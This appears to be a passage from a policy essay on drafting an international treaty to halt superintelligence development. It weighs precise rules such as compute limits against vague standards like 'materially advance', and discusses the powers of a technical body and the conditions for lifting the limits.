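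The difference matters a great deal to a clause about material advances. Suppose a treaty counts saving three months as a material advance, and AI accounts for the whole change in speed. A company that used its models as researchers would reach that threshold after three months at METR's central estimate, six weeks at the top of the range, and ten months at the bottom. A company like the one in Google's October report would never reach it.

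*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that resembles the earlier-arrival reading of "materially". The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. A treaty could borrow the definition, but an inspector would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

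The view from August 2025 is therefore out of date, at least for the strongest models. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that controls on training alone would not be enough once AI could substantially automate its own development. A treaty signed in 2025 would have left in use only the models that existed then, while a treaty signed later would leave stronger ones in use.

A frozen model under a treaty might still achieve less than the same model does at Anthropic, because it could not run large training experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computation for experiments would hold AI researchers back, but that a shortage could still slow them later. He also attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns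 from rewards.

The drafts already cover some of this work. Each party must stop banned research by any "entity" in its territory, and a company that tells a model to search for better training algorithms is conducting that research. But such research is hard to detect. One verification method mentioned by Scher and colleagues is to connect chips with slow cables, which permit inference but not large-scale training. These cables would not stop a model from doing research, so inspectors would have to look at what people were asking models to do, which would expose a great deal of private and commercial work.

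### A more efficient chip for phones

The phone chip shows how a list can cover too much. The book version restricts the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips". *Article II* defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI computations and names neural processing units (NPUs), which many phones contain. A manufacturer could reply that the processor as a whole is for running a phone. That argument would probably succeed if the NPU were a small part of the chip, but it might fail if the NPU were a separate component.

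The definition of a chip cluster has a similar problem. It covers any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, and chips can count as a cluster simply because they are in the same place. If a phone's NPU had a hundredth of an H100's capacity, the text would allow officials to require international monitoring of a warehouse with more than 1,600 phones, although no sensible official would insist on it.

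The November version is more lenient toward phones, because its research article restricts "only" work that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification. Work on an ordinary phone chip does neither, so the word "materially" exempts the phone maker, though it causes problems for agent software. This would change if consumer devices became good at training, and Scher and colleagues mention research into such hardware as something the technical body might need to restrict later.

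### Hernández's case for precise limits

Katalina Hernández, the lawyer who criticised bans that define AI by its outcome, would be less willing to accept a word like "materially". She argues that a ban must name precursor capabilities and set a precise limit for each. Her illustrative examples are an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically.

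She reasons from corporate practice. Multinational companies arrange their affairs to stop just short of tax evasion, and she estimates that they get away with perhaps 80 per cent of what the law was meant to prevent. Company lawyers would treat a vague AI ban the same way. She argues that society can absorb that much avoidance of tax law, but not of a ban on dangerous AI. She expects that if specialists did not define the dangerous capabilities, legislators would fall back on limits on computation, and lawyers would find ways round those too.

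She cites nuclear arms control as the model, but most of her numbers come from inspection goals (for plutonium and highly enriched uranium) or an export benchmark (for missiles) rather than treaty limits. The complete test ban she mentions has never entered into force, while the NPT has lasted more than half a century without defining "manufacture".

The 2015 deal with Iran, which capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, is a better example. Scher and colleagues point to another, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. States can agree on exact limits when instruments can measure what they want to limit, but nobody has such an instrument for deception. Measuring research ability is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* when they tested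 public models for METR.

One reader of Hernández's argument also pointed out that most of the proposals he had seen do limit computation or chips. Hernández accepted that her claim was too broad and that a limit on chips, though imperfect, was at least workable. Another reader noted that campaigners can ask for a ban in a few words and leave the details to the statute. She agreed, but said campaigners need an answer ready when a legislator asks exactly what they want to prohibit.

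A third reader would start with a deliberately broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, because a ban that waits for an accurate definition may come too late. A fourth thought that national leaders who truly feared ASI would publish a list of forbidden activities and also forbid any route not on the list. Hernández replied that company lawyers would still have the job of finding a way around the signed text. She is right about companies, but between states the threat behind the text may matter more than its wording, and a general prohibition gives a government something to cite when it objects to a new route.

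### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers would describe this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature decides in advance what is too fast, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because a court decides afterwards whether the driver met it. Rules take more work to write well but less to apply, and they give people clear notice. Standards can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, but people can't be sure what a standard requires until somebody with authority has ruled.

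The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a rule, while "materially advance" is a standard. If scientists can be imprisoned for violations, the ban should be a rule. A standard is better for covering new routes to a poorly understood technology, provided both sides accept whoever applies it. Courts fill that role in domestic law, but treaties often have no equivalent.

A rule is also weaker when it limits a proxy instead of the thing people fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they limit computation because, they say, nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The Institute for Law & AI calls the risk that a rule's proxy stops tracking its aim "misspecification". The training method that needs less computation makes the limit too loose, and agent software makes a model more capable without adding to the computation counted.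 The limit can also be too tight, since a large model that only forecasts the weather might exceed it without being dangerous.

A precise definition can still cover the wrong things. A reader of Hernández's argument gave the example of the former American ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features. The list made clear which guns were banned, but in his view many of the features concerned a gun's appearance, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

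Another forum reader summarised the article on research to MIRI's drafters as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and bans it, and asked what category could define the banned research instead. He offered some ideas, which he called bad and meant to prompt better ones. One was to require a researcher to declare one narrow task, such as predicting how proteins interact. Another was to ban a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there.

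The copying test does quite well on the hard cases. It would ban the cheaper training method and general agent software, because both would work in many fields, and it would allow a model that handles only proteins. It would also ban much of the interpretability research, because a good technique for understanding one model is useful for others. One of the drafters replied that they had no good answers yet about the details of the treaty's article on research.

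### A technical body that can redraw the line

The drafters address misspecification by allowing the rules to be changed quickly. In the November version, the Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to the limits and definitions. If waiting would be a security risk, its Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of a monitored cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lasts thirty days, after which it needs approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

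Article III of the book version, in *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the head of its agency the same thirty days. The council then tries for 24 hours to reach consensus. If it fails, a majority of the members voting decides.

If somebody published the training method that needs a tenth of the compute, the Director-General could cut the main limit to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP the same day under either version. But under the November version, either the United States or China could restore the old limit a month later by refusing consent. A government whose developers were best placed to use the method would have a motive to refuse. The book version avoids that veto, but it could bind the United States or China to a limit it had voted against, which makes both countries less likely to join.

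Other countries have more reason to complain about consent. MIRI envisages that the council may only ever consist of the United States and China, so those two governments could tighten limits that other countries would have to obey. The IAEA's Board has a similar power over some of its lists, but those lists only create duties to report, whereas the technical body here could make lawful research a violation.

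Scientists and companies also need fair notice. If the limit were lowered, a training run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP might become unlawful overnight. Under *Article II*, anyone who continued without authorisation would then be presumed to be trying to build ASI. Drafters could make this fairer by requiring developers to stop at once but punishing only what they did after receiving notice. The drafts let researchers ask the body to clarify a boundary, which helps people who know they are near one.

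The power could also be abused. The council appoints the Director-General and can dismiss them at any time. The Director-General may exempt activities "deemed safe" from the training limits, subject to the council's veto. The two leading AI powers could therefore approve each other's projects while refusing everyone else's. The forum reader who asked about categories also worried that a committee under pressure could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary.

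American nuclear law offers some precedent for putting research under an official's discretion. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, including a private citizen, unless a commission released it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A government can therefore run such a system for decades while its legal basis remains unsettled.

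### When to lift the limits

A body that can tighten the limits also needs some basis for relaxing them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight international arrangements, including the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None set out conditions for ending the arrangement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave early.

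Finke judges possible conditions mainly by whether they track the real risk, how much freedom they leave states, and whether everyone can tell when they have been met. These criteria conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident, and a good record with restricted systems is little evidence about unrestricted ones. Progress in safety research tracks the risk best, but experts disagree on how much progress would be enough.

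He therefore recommends deferring the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties had not agreed on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw on four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

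States are more likely to sign this plan than a halt that might last for decades, which Scher and colleagues want to make possible. But a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Five years is also a long time to leave a proxy unchanged. If restrictions on research failed and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the end of the period would be equivalent to one of about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the start, making the limit 243 times looser without a vote to relax it.
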